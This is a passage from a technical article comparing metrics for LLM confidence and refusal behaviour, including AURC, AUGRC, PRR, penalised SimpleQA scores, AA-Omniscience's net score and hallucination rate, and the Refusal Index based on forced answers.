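Excess AURC is meant to measure the ranking alone, so it subtracts the lowest AURC that any ranking of the same answers could achieve. This barely changes the penalty for a confident error. With four errors in 100 answers, the lowest possible AURC is 0.0010, so the excess is 0.051 for score X and 0.011 for score Y.

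Excess AURC still depends on the error rate, as Traub and colleagues note. A random ranking has an excess of about 0.31 if 40% of answers are wrong and about 0.09 if 10% are, although AUROC averages 0.50 in both cases. Subtracting the optimal value from AUGRC in the same way leaves (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc). Dividing this by acc × (1 − acc) removes the error rate completely, but the result is 1 − AUROC, which is equivalent to reporting AUROC.

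The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, and errors at the top still lower it far more than errors further down. Scores X and Y both have an AUROC of 0.75, but Y has a PRR of 0.71 and X has a PRR of −0.32, which is worse than random. A reader who saw only the PRR values might think that score X was useless, even though it puts three of its four errors in the last three places.

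PRR has an advantage for answers of graded quality, such as translations and summaries, because it can use the quality grades directly. Vashurin and colleagues point out that AUROC requires a cut-off between good and bad outputs, and that researchers have chosen it rather arbitrarily. Under PRR, a confident summary with a quality of 0.7 out of 1 lowers the score 30% as much as a worthless one at the same place in the ranking.

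### Log and Brier scores

The log and Brier scores depend on the confidence value, not on its rank. For a wrong answer given with confidence p, the log penalty is −ln(1 − p) and the Brier penalty is p². For a correct answer, the penalties are −ln p and (1 − p)². Lower totals are better.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
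| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 |

One wrong answer given with complete confidence makes a model's average log score infinite, however good its other answers are. The Brier score is bounded, so raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.17 to that answer's score.

The log score's penalty for a wrong answer has the same form as the AURC weight that Zhou and colleagues derived, −ln(1 − G), with stated confidence in place of the share of answers ranked lower. AURC therefore penalises errors at the top of the ranking almost as heavily as the log score does, but it uses only the order of the confidence values, not their size. If a model's confidences all lie between 0.50 and 0.60, a wrong answer at 0.60 has a log penalty of only 0.92, but AURC gives it the full penalty for rank 1. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) makes a similar comparison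 between AURC and the inverse focal loss, a training objective that gives extra weight to examples on which the model is confident.

Traub and colleagues object that log and Brier scores mix ranking with calibration. If recalibration lowers a model's confidence in a wrong answer from 0.95 to 0.85, the log penalty falls from 3.00 to 1.90 even if the order of the answers stays the same. These scores also require probabilities, so an evaluator can't apply them to semantic entropy without first converting it. But sensitivity to confidence values is useful if users will read the numbers. A wrong answer labelled "99% certain" may do more harm than one labelled "60% certain", and rank-based metrics don't measure that difference.

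### A change of order at 30% rejection

Confident errors can be harmful in function calling, because the language model writes commands for other software to run, such as a bank transfer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty scores on such commands using eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters.

They compared a token-probability score for the whole command with semantic entropy over ten samples. They also adapted each method to commands. The adapted probability score uses only tokens that affect a command's meaning, such as function names and values. The adapted semantic entropy groups samples by parsed structure instead of exact text, so argument order doesn't matter.

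The table gives averages over the eight models on the combined set of answerable tasks. NAURC is AURC rescaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. "PRR to 30%" covers only rejection rates from 0 to 30%.

| Score | AUROC | NAURC (lower is better) | PRR to 30% | PRR to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Token probability, adapted | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
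| Semantic entropy, exact text | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Adapted semantic entropy has a lower AUROC and a much worse NAURC than plain token probability, but it does better at rejection rates up to 30%. By 50%, token probability is slightly better.

The order can change because PRR to 30% does not distinguish among the most confident errors. If 100 commands are ranked from most to least confident, errors at ranks 1 and 70 both remain at every rejection rate up to 30%, so PRR penalizes them equally. NAURC also covers higher rejection rates, at which only the error at rank 1 remains, so it penalizes that error more.

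Semantic entropy probably leaves more errors near the top of the ranking in this setting. The models assigned an average probability of 0.97 to each token of a command, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, so repeated samples often agreed. For one wrong command that Ye and colleagues examined, all the samples had the same meaning as the original and differed only in punctuation, so the adapted semantic entropy would be zero.

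The evidence for the change of order is modest. The gap of 0.03 is smaller than the typical standard error of about 0.05 for one model, and Ye and colleagues did not test its significance. Adapted semantic entropy was ahead on all eight answerable sets, but those sets reuse the same four groups of tasks, so the eight results are not independent.

On two further sets, which included requests that no available function could satisfy, plain token probability was ahead even at 30%. The correct response to these requests is to make no call, which leaves no command to score, so Ye and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model made a call anyway. That left between 37 and 215 of the 240 requests, depending on the model, so each model's test set depended partly on which requests it refused.

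### Ties, endpoints and small test sets

The penalty for a confident error also depends on how the evaluator computes the metric. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for AURC, which assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, but semantic entropy often produces ties. Suppose 40 of 100 answers have an entropy of zero and one of those 40 is wrong. The error adds 0.052 to AURC if the software lists it first among the 40, 0.009 if it lists it last, and 0.019 on average over all orders. For AUGRC, the three values are 0.0100, 0.0061 and 0.0081.

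*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) handles ties in AUGRC by giving each tied answer the average weight of the tied places. It also finds that a small difference in how evaluators compute the area can change a comparison. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives a charge of (n − k + ½)/n², which is 1/(2n²) less per error than the formula used here. For the model with 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, this lowers AUGRC from 0.154 to 0.152. The appendix to Traub and colleagues' paper prints (n − k − 1)/n², which must be a slip because it gives a negative charge for an error in last place.

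A published AURC can be impossible to interpret if the study doesn't state the range of coverage it used. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study that left this out. The study reported the same AURC, 0.311, for a yes-or-no flag and for a more detailed count, which suggests that the area was cut off at 73.7% coverage, where the flag stopped separating answers. But the study also reported 0.068 for a perfect ranking, which would have been only about 0.01 with that cutoff. The reproduction therefore computed AURC with and without the cutoff, and averaged over 50 random orders of the tied answers.

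Small test sets add random error, especially at the top of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues show that the standard formula for AURC is biased but approaches the true value as the test set grows. With 100 answers, their formulas give the most confident answer a weight of 5.19, with a typical error of about 1.3. An answer in the middle gets a weight of about 0.7, with a typical error of about 0.1. Their bound on the overall error for n answers is proportional to √(ln n / n), so going from 100 to 10,000 answers reduces it about sevenfold, compared with tenfold for the error of an ordinary average. In tests on images and product reviews, estimates from larger samples moved closer to the AURC of the full test set.

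### Whether the heavy weight is a flaw

Three of the people who proposed AUGRC had earlier recommended AURC. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues wanted a single number that covered both accuracy and ranking, and they considered AURC's weighting of the two meaningful. They rejected AUROC on its own because a method that makes a classifier less accurate may add easily detected errors and so raise AUROC. Counting refusals as errors has the same effect. Traub and colleagues, who proposed AUGRC, still wanted to cover both accuracy and ranking but concluded that AURC gives confident errors too much weight.

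Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is useful to a patient who wants to know how far to trust an accepted diagnosis. But they argue that it is the wrong quantity to average over thresholds, because a developer wants to know how often any incoming case will lead to an undetected error, which is what generalised risk directly measures.

Requiring a metric to always improve with accuracy and AUROC assumes that AUROC defines a good ranking. This rules out any metric that can separate score X from score Y, which have the same accuracy and AUROC. Someone who thinks an error at rank 1 is worse than one at rank 73 has no reason to accept the requirement.

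Searches found no direct reply to Traub and colleagues, but *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC and kept excess AURC as a headline metric. The paper focuses mainly on the error rate at low coverage, which AUGRC weights less. It also notes that methods with the same AUROC can have different concentrations of confident errors. In its experiments, AUGRC and excess AURC ranked methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

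AURC suits a user who might choose any level of coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that AURC estimates the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. For an error at rank 1 of 100, 56% of the penalty comes from coverage levels of 10% or less, where the operator withholds at least 90 of the 100 answers. A laboratory that automates only its most certain results might work in that range, but a general question-answering service would be of little use there.

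AURC's heavy weight on the most confident errors is therefore justified if the system will run at low coverage, and misleading otherwise. An operator who would never withhold more than half of the answers can average selective risk only over coverage levels from 50% to 100%. Every error among the 50 most confident answers then adds the same amount to the average. On that range, the average selective risk is 1.5% for score X and 2.4% for score Y, which reverses AURC's ranking.

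## Scoring refusals with penalties and partial credit

Another family of scores assigns an explicit value to each outcome, which specifies how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. The ranking metrics leave this unspecified. These scores evaluate the model's decision to answer, so they need only the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, not the confidence value for each answer that the log and Brier scores require.

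### Four scores from three counts

SimpleQA is a widely used set of short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They say an ideal model would get as many questions right as possible and not attempt those it isn't confident about.

Let c be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and r the share it refuses. The share it answers wrongly is then w = 1 − c − r, and four scores are in common use:

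- Accuracy is c.
- Accuracy among attempted is c/(1 − r).
- The SimpleQA F-score is the harmonic mean of those two, which simplifies to 2c/(2 − r).
- The penalised score is c − L × w, where L is the number of points lost for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns none.

The table applies them to the invented model that gets 60 of 100 questions right when it answers everything. The penalised scores are in points per 100 questions.

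| Questions refused | Accuracy | Accuracy among attempted | F-score | Penalised, L = 1 | Penalised, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 20 | −60 |
| 20 at random | 48% | 60% | 0.53 | 16 | −48 |
| 50 at random | 30% | 60% | 0.40 | 10 | −30 |
| 20 it would have got wrong | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 it would have got right | 40% | 50% | 0.44 | 0 | −80 |
| All | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

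Refusing a question never raises a model's accuracy. Random refusals don't affect accuracy among attempted questions, but a model can reach 100% on that metric by answering only the one question it is surest of. This strategy gets a low F-score, only 0.02 for one correct answer and 99 refusals.

However, the F-score still rewards guessing. Answering one more question raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. That threshold is 30% for the model with an F-score of 0.60 but only 10% for a model with an F-score of 0.20, so the F-score rewards guessing most in the weakest models.

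### What the penalty implies

Under the penalised score, suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average and refusing earns nothing, so answering pays only if

p > L/(1 + L)

This threshold, t, is 0 when L is 0, 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. It also applies to the total penalised score, which is positive exactly when accuracy among attempted questions is above t.

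At L = 3, the invented model's accuracy of 60% is below the threshold of 75%, and each answer loses 0.6 points on average. Refusing more questions will therefore tend to raise the score, even if the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The score is −60 with no refusals, −30 after refusing half the questions at random, and 0 after refusing them all.

Even refusals that are worse than random can raise the score. A refusal gains L points if it replaces an error and loses one point if it replaces a correct answer. Refusals therefore raise the score if more than 1/(1 + L) of them replace errors, which is 25% at L = 3. Suppose the model refuses 20 questions and would have got 14 right and 6 wrong. Only 30% of these refusals replace errors, compared with 40% if it had picked questions at random, yet the score rises from −60 to −56.

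At L = 1 the bias can go in the opposite direction. Refusals raise the score only if more than half of them replace errors, so refusing 11 questions the model would have got right and 9 it would have got wrong lowers the score from 20 to 18, even though this selection is better than random.

Whether adding an "Unknown" option raises or lowers a model's score can depend on L. On the FLD logic problems described earlier, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash often chose "Unknown", adding the option would lower its score from 57 to 48 at L = 1 but raise it from 14 to 39 at L = 3.

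This is fine if the score is meant to measure usefulness. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, a model that is right 60% of the time does more harm than good, and its users are better off if it refuses to answer. The refusal artefact appears when a reader takes the higher score as evidence that the model can distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones.

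### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and refused 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and refused 52%. The scores below follow from these figures.

| Score | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
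|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy among attempted | 46% | 24% |
| F-score | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Penalised, L = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Penalised, L = 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Penalised, L = 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini does better only on accuracy. The order reverses at the penalty L where the two penalised scores are equal: 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, so L = 2/49, or about 0.04. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. The newer model is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

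Any two systems tie when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the difference in their shares of correct answers divided by the difference in their shares of wrong answers.

Neither model does well by the stricter standards. Both score below zero at L = 1, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would beat them.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models keep guessing because the main benchmarks reward it. When a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, a guess never scores lower than a refusal and might score higher. They checked ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Only WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.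 Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 out of 10 as an unhelpful response, while a fair response with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but they include several that developers regularly report, such as GPQA and SWE-bench. One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure false answers, because a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence each time.

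Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. The rule can either subtract L points for a wrong answer, or give t points for a refusal and none for a wrong answer. The two versions rank systems identically when t = L/(1 + L). With t = 0.75, the invented model gets 60 points out of 100 by answering everything, 67.5 by refusing half at random and 75 by refusing everything. Subtracting 75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the earlier scores of −60, −30 and 0. Kalai and colleagues used partial credit in their main experiment because they found its incentive easier to understand.

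Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and if not, it refuses. They ran the experiment in February 2026 with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table gives the mean score per question without the check and then with it.

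| Model | L = 0, rule unstated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule unstated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

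When the rule was not stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy (the L = 0 column), so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. The check helped at every penalty when the rule was stated, but the small gains at L = 0 come from a different procedure. Refusing is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead chose the better of its two responses.

To improve the scores at L = 1, the check must have removed errors at a higher rate than correct answers, because every model's score was already above zero and random refusals would have pulled it down towards zero. For the unstated rule, the score at L = 0 minus the score at L = 1 gives the share of wrong answers, which fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4.

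For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%. It was also the only one of the four models that refused often without the check, on about a third of the questions. This fits the earlier argument that a model that already refuses when unsure mostly makes errors that it repeats from sample to sample, which a check that compares two samples can't catch. With only four models, this is weak evidence at best.

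Kalai and colleagues report that, without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9 even though the prompt stated the rule. Always refusing would have scored higher. Fewer than 75% of their answers were therefore right when the prompt set the threshold at 75%, and fewer than 90% when it set the threshold at 90%. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed the rule would have scored above zero, so the result is good evidence of overconfidence. The check raised the scores at these penalties too, but these gains are weaker evidence for the check than the gains at L = 1, because random refusals would also raise a score that starts below zero.

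### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the best-known leaderboard with a penalty for wrong answers. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that refusing is better than being wrong. A grading model then labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

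The headline score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is the penalised score with L = 1, and partially correct answers neither add nor subtract points. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested. They consider this a minor problem because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%.

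But a model can benefit without refusing everything. In the published results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, while GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, answered 39% correctly and about 49% wrongly. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives net scores of about −6 for Haiku and −10 for GPT-5, although the answers they gave were about equally likely to be right, at 42% and 44%. If GPT-5 had refused questions at random until it gave as few answers as Haiku, its net score would have been about −4, no worse than Haiku's. Haiku's refusals may still have been well chosen, since a model that knows less has to choose carefully to be right 42% of the time, but we can't tell from the net score.

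The leaderboard's second metric, the hallucination rate, is more exposed to the artefact. It divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + refused)

For the invented model, which gives no partially correct answers, the results are as follows.

| Questions refused | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
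| None | 100% |
| 20 at random | 62% |
| 50 at random | 29% |
| 20 it would have got wrong | 50% |
| 20 it would have got right | 67% |
| All | 0% |

Refusing 20 questions that the model could answer correctly cuts the rate by a third, nearly as much as refusing 20 at random. A model that never refuses has a rate of 100% regardless of its accuracy, unless all its answers are correct or some are partially correct.

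The name "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which then led the index. To beat the previous leader's index score of 4.8 with that rate, the model must have answered at least 49% of all questions correctly, so the 88% can't be the share of its answers that were false.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one, removing questions that had become too easy. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with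 its net score implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.5.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three by net score, so its net score can't be above 46 and its accuracy can't be much above 48%. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. That means at most 1% of its responses were wrong, but a model could get the same rate by answering almost nothing.

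The hallucination rate also affects the company's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Raschka writes in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 and the "non-hallucination rate" another 5%. If the latter is one minus the hallucination rate, the invented model would get 6.0 points from these two components by answering everything and 6.7 by refusing 20 questions at random. It would get 5.0 points by refusing everything, which is more than a model with an accuracy below 50% would get by answering every question, if none of its answers were partially correct.

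### Who should set the penalty

A penalty of 1 implies that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. Kalai and colleagues think this is better than no penalty but wrong for many uses, since making up what an acronym stands for does less damage than making up a lift's load limit. OpenAI's published principles for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much.

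One fairly neutral choice is to set the penalty L so that a blind guess scores zero on average. OpenAI notes that some standardised tests have long deducted marks for wrong answers for this purpose. On a question with four options, this gives L = 1/3 (0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0). Any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right still gains marks on average, so this penalty is far too lenient for medicine or law. For open questions, where a blind guess is almost never right, the penalty would be close to zero.

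The people affected by errors are better placed to choose L than the designer of a general benchmark. A hospital might set L at 20 for wrong doses, while a quiz app might set it at 0.2. If a benchmark publishes the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, each can compute its own score. They could not do this from a single net score. At L = 1, a score of 20 could come from 60% correct and 40% wrong, or from 20% correct and no errors, but at L = 3 those two models would score −60 and 20.

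Publishing the shares is enough only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the penalty. If the prompt states the scoring rule, the model may refuse more often at L = 9 than at L = 1, so the shares at L = 1 no longer predict the score at L = 9. The evaluator then has to run the test again for each penalty, as Kalai and colleagues did.

### Knowledge or obedience

A stated scoring rule can make models easier to compare, because it removes the need to guess what the evaluator wants. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, with and without a statement that errors carried no penalty.

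| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, no penalty stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, rule unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, no penalty stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini when the rule was unstated, but GPT-5-mini was more accurate by a small, statistically significant margin when the rule was stated. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first comparison because it refused to answer some questions, so a reader who took accuracy as a measure of knowledge would have picked the wrong model.

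When the penalty is above zero, the score depends on more than the model's knowledge. The model also has to estimate its chance of being right and apply the threshold. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions correctly but can't identify which ones. At L = 3, the model that ignores the rule scores −60. The other estimates its chance of being right at 60%, which is below the threshold, so it refuses every question and scores 0. Their scores differ by 60 points although they have the same knowledge and are equally unable to detect their own errors.

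Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models refused more as the stated threshold rose. Without the consistency check, stating the rule at L = 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Random refusals would have lowered these scores, so the models must have had some ability to identify doubtful answers that they did not fully use until the prompt stated the rule. Scores under a stated rule therefore depend on both how well a model follows the instruction and how well it identifies doubtful answers.

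The models' negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 are harder to interpret. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have estimated them well but answered even when those chances were below the threshold. Either way, an operator who relied on a stated threshold of 75% would get answers that are right less than 75% of the time. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can recognise its own errors would need to separate these two explanations, for instance by also asking the model how confident it is in each answer.

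Kalai and colleagues concede that unstated scoring rules are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model can therefore do well under stated rules and still guess freely in conversation. Their three-way grading also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than a refusal and less harmful than a confident error.

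Prompts change how often a model refuses, so they can change any of these scores without changing which questions it can answer correctly. The Refusal Index, which measures whether a model refuses the questions it would otherwise get wrong, is an attempt to avoid this dependence on the refusal rate.

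## Testing whether refusals fall on questions the model would get wrong

A model's answers and confidence scores can't show whether it would have correctly answered the questions it refused. The most direct way to find out is to tell the model that it must answer them.

### Forced answers

The evaluator first runs the test with refusals allowed (the free pass), then gives the model the refused questions again with a prompt that requires an answer (the forced pass). The evaluator grades the answers, so every question has a right-or-wrong label that doesn't depend on whether the model refused it.

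With these labels, random refusals lower AUROC instead of raising it. Suppose a confidence score has an AUROC of a when the model answers everything. The model then refuses a share r of the questions at random, and all refusals share the lowest place in the ranking. A pair of one right and one wrong answer falls into one of four cases:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Share of pairs | Share of these in the right order |
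|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Given | (1 − r)² | a |
| Given | Refused | r(1 − r) | 1 |
| Refused | Given | r(1 − r) | 0 |
| Refused | Refused | r² | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

AUROC = (1 − r)² a + r(1 − r) + r²/2

which simplifies to 0.5 + (1 − r)²(a − 0.5). Random refusals therefore pull AUROC towards 0.5, and they can't lift a worthless score above it. With an AUROC of 0.70 before refusals, refusing 20% of questions at random gives 0.63, and refusing half gives 0.55. Counting every refusal as an error gave 0.82 and 0.91.

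For the 100 questions with 60 correct answers, 20 easy errors and 20 confident errors, the two kinds of label compare as follows.

| Questions refused | AUROC, refusals as errors | AUROC, forced-answer labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 at random | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The 20 easy errors | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The 20 confident errors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 it would have got right | 0.83 | 0.50 |

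The two sets of labels differ only on questions the model refused but would have got right. Forced-answer labels penalise those refusals, while the usual labels reward them. The AUROC in the last column still measures the confidence score and the refusals together, so testing the refusals alone requires a different calculation.

### The Refusal Index

IDK precision, the share of refusals that replaced an error, is easy to compute from forced answers, but it depends on how often the model refuses. A model may reach 100% by refusing only its five most doubtful questions, but it can't score above its error rate if it refuses every question. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* proposes the Refusal Index to remove this dependence. The index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the model's probability of refusing and its probability of being wrong. It is 0 if the two are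 unrelated and 1 if ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order.

One run shows whether the model refused a question, but not how likely it was to refuse. The paper therefore estimates the correlation indirectly:

1. Run the free pass and the forced pass.
2. Count the questions in a two-by-two table: refused or answered, and right or wrong.
3. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its difficulty, and that these scores are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ. The model refuses when the refusal score passes a threshold, and is wrong when the difficulty score passes another. The refusal rate and the error rate determine the two thresholds.
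4. Find the ρ that best reproduces the four counts. Statisticians call this the tetrachoric correlation.
5. Convert it to a rank correlation: Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose the model, which would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, refuses 20 of the 100 and would have got 14 of those 20 wrong. Random refusals would have included 8 errors on average. The best-fitting ρ is about 0.52, which gives a Refusal Index of 0.50. The table compares this case with one in which a more cautious prompt makes the same model refuse 50 questions without changing ρ.

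| | 20 refused | 50 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have been wrong | 14 | about 28 |
| Refused, would have been right | 6 | about 22 |
| IDK precision | 70% | 57% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 38% |
| Accuracy among attempted | 68% | 76% |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Refusal Index | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Signal-detection theory gives a similar result with less computation. The evaluator calculates the shares of would-be errors and would-be correct answers that the model refused, then converts each share to a z-value on the normal curve. The first z-value minus the second is d′, which measures discrimination. The negative of their average is the criterion, which measures reluctance to refuse. In the example, d′ is about 0.90 at both refusal rates, while the criterion falls from 0.83 to about −0.10.

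In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this split to decisions about whether to use a tool. Two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it in most cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used the split to test whether AI agents decline tasks they shouldn't do, and found that the models differ in discrimination as well as in how readily they act.

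### How well the Refusal Index works

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tested the Refusal Index on 16 models from 2024 and 2025, using five datasets: SimpleQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, and three sets in which the model answers from supplied text. On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The index can rank models very differently from the F-score. GPT-4.1 refused 6% of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. GPT-4.1 had the higher F-score (0.35 compared with 0.15) but the lower Refusal Index (0.28 compared with 0.52).

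To test the stability of the metrics, the researchers ran five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The table gives each metric's standard deviation across the prompts, divided by its mean and averaged over the models.

| Metric | Relative variation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.31 |
| F-score | 0.22 |
| Accuracy among attempted | 0.19 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 |

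Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with a variation of 0.23 in its Refusal Index. The paper also reports the change between the most and least cautious prompts, which averages +0.07 of the index's mean value. That average understates how much the index changes because increases for some models cancel decreases for others. The average absolute change is about 0.18, still much less than the 0.54 for the F-score.

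The researchers also computed the AUROC of their sampling-based confidence score, which is the share of 100 responses that are not refusals. Across models, the Refusal Index correlated with this AUROC at 85%, more strongly than any other metric tested. Both measures come from the model's refusals, so their agreement doesn't independently validate the index, but it suggests that two passes can replace 100 samples.

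The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently than the F-score does. The paper compares rankings across eight settings using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all rankings are identical and about 0.25 when they are random. W is 0.90 for the F-score and 0.47 for the index. Much of the F-score's consistency comes from accuracy, because a more accurate model tends to score higher in every setting. With the effect of accuracy statistically removed, W falls to 0.10 for the F-score but is 0.50 for the index. With the effect of the refusal rate removed instead, W is 0.48 for the F-score and only 0.35 for the index. A model's rank by the index on one dataset is therefore only a moderate guide to its rank on another.

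The assumption that scores are jointly normal is hard to check. The paper reports that it fits better on average than three alternatives. But for a given refusal rate and error rate, the two-by-two table has only one free number, and an alternative with an adjustable correlation can match that number exactly unless it lies outside the alternative's range. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for which assumption is right. The index's stability across prompts is better evidence, because a badly wrong assumption would make the index drift as the refusal rate changed.

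The forced pass also uses a different prompt. Its ten worked examples all have answers, while up to six of the ten examples in the free pass show a refusal. The model might therefore have answered differently in the free pass if it had not refused. The researchers found that answers given under different prompts were both right or both wrong for more than 90% of the questions answered under both. This check leaves out the refused questions, which are the only ones that need forced answers. If a model still refuses in the forced pass, the researchers count the response as wrong. This favours the model, but they report that most models rarely refused in that pass.

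The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to reach the same precision. Its estimates can be poor for models that answer almost nothing correctly. Gemma 3 12B got 5% of SimpleQA right, and its published index of 0.25 lies outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19, which suggests a mistake in one of the figures.

### Refusals caused by an extra option

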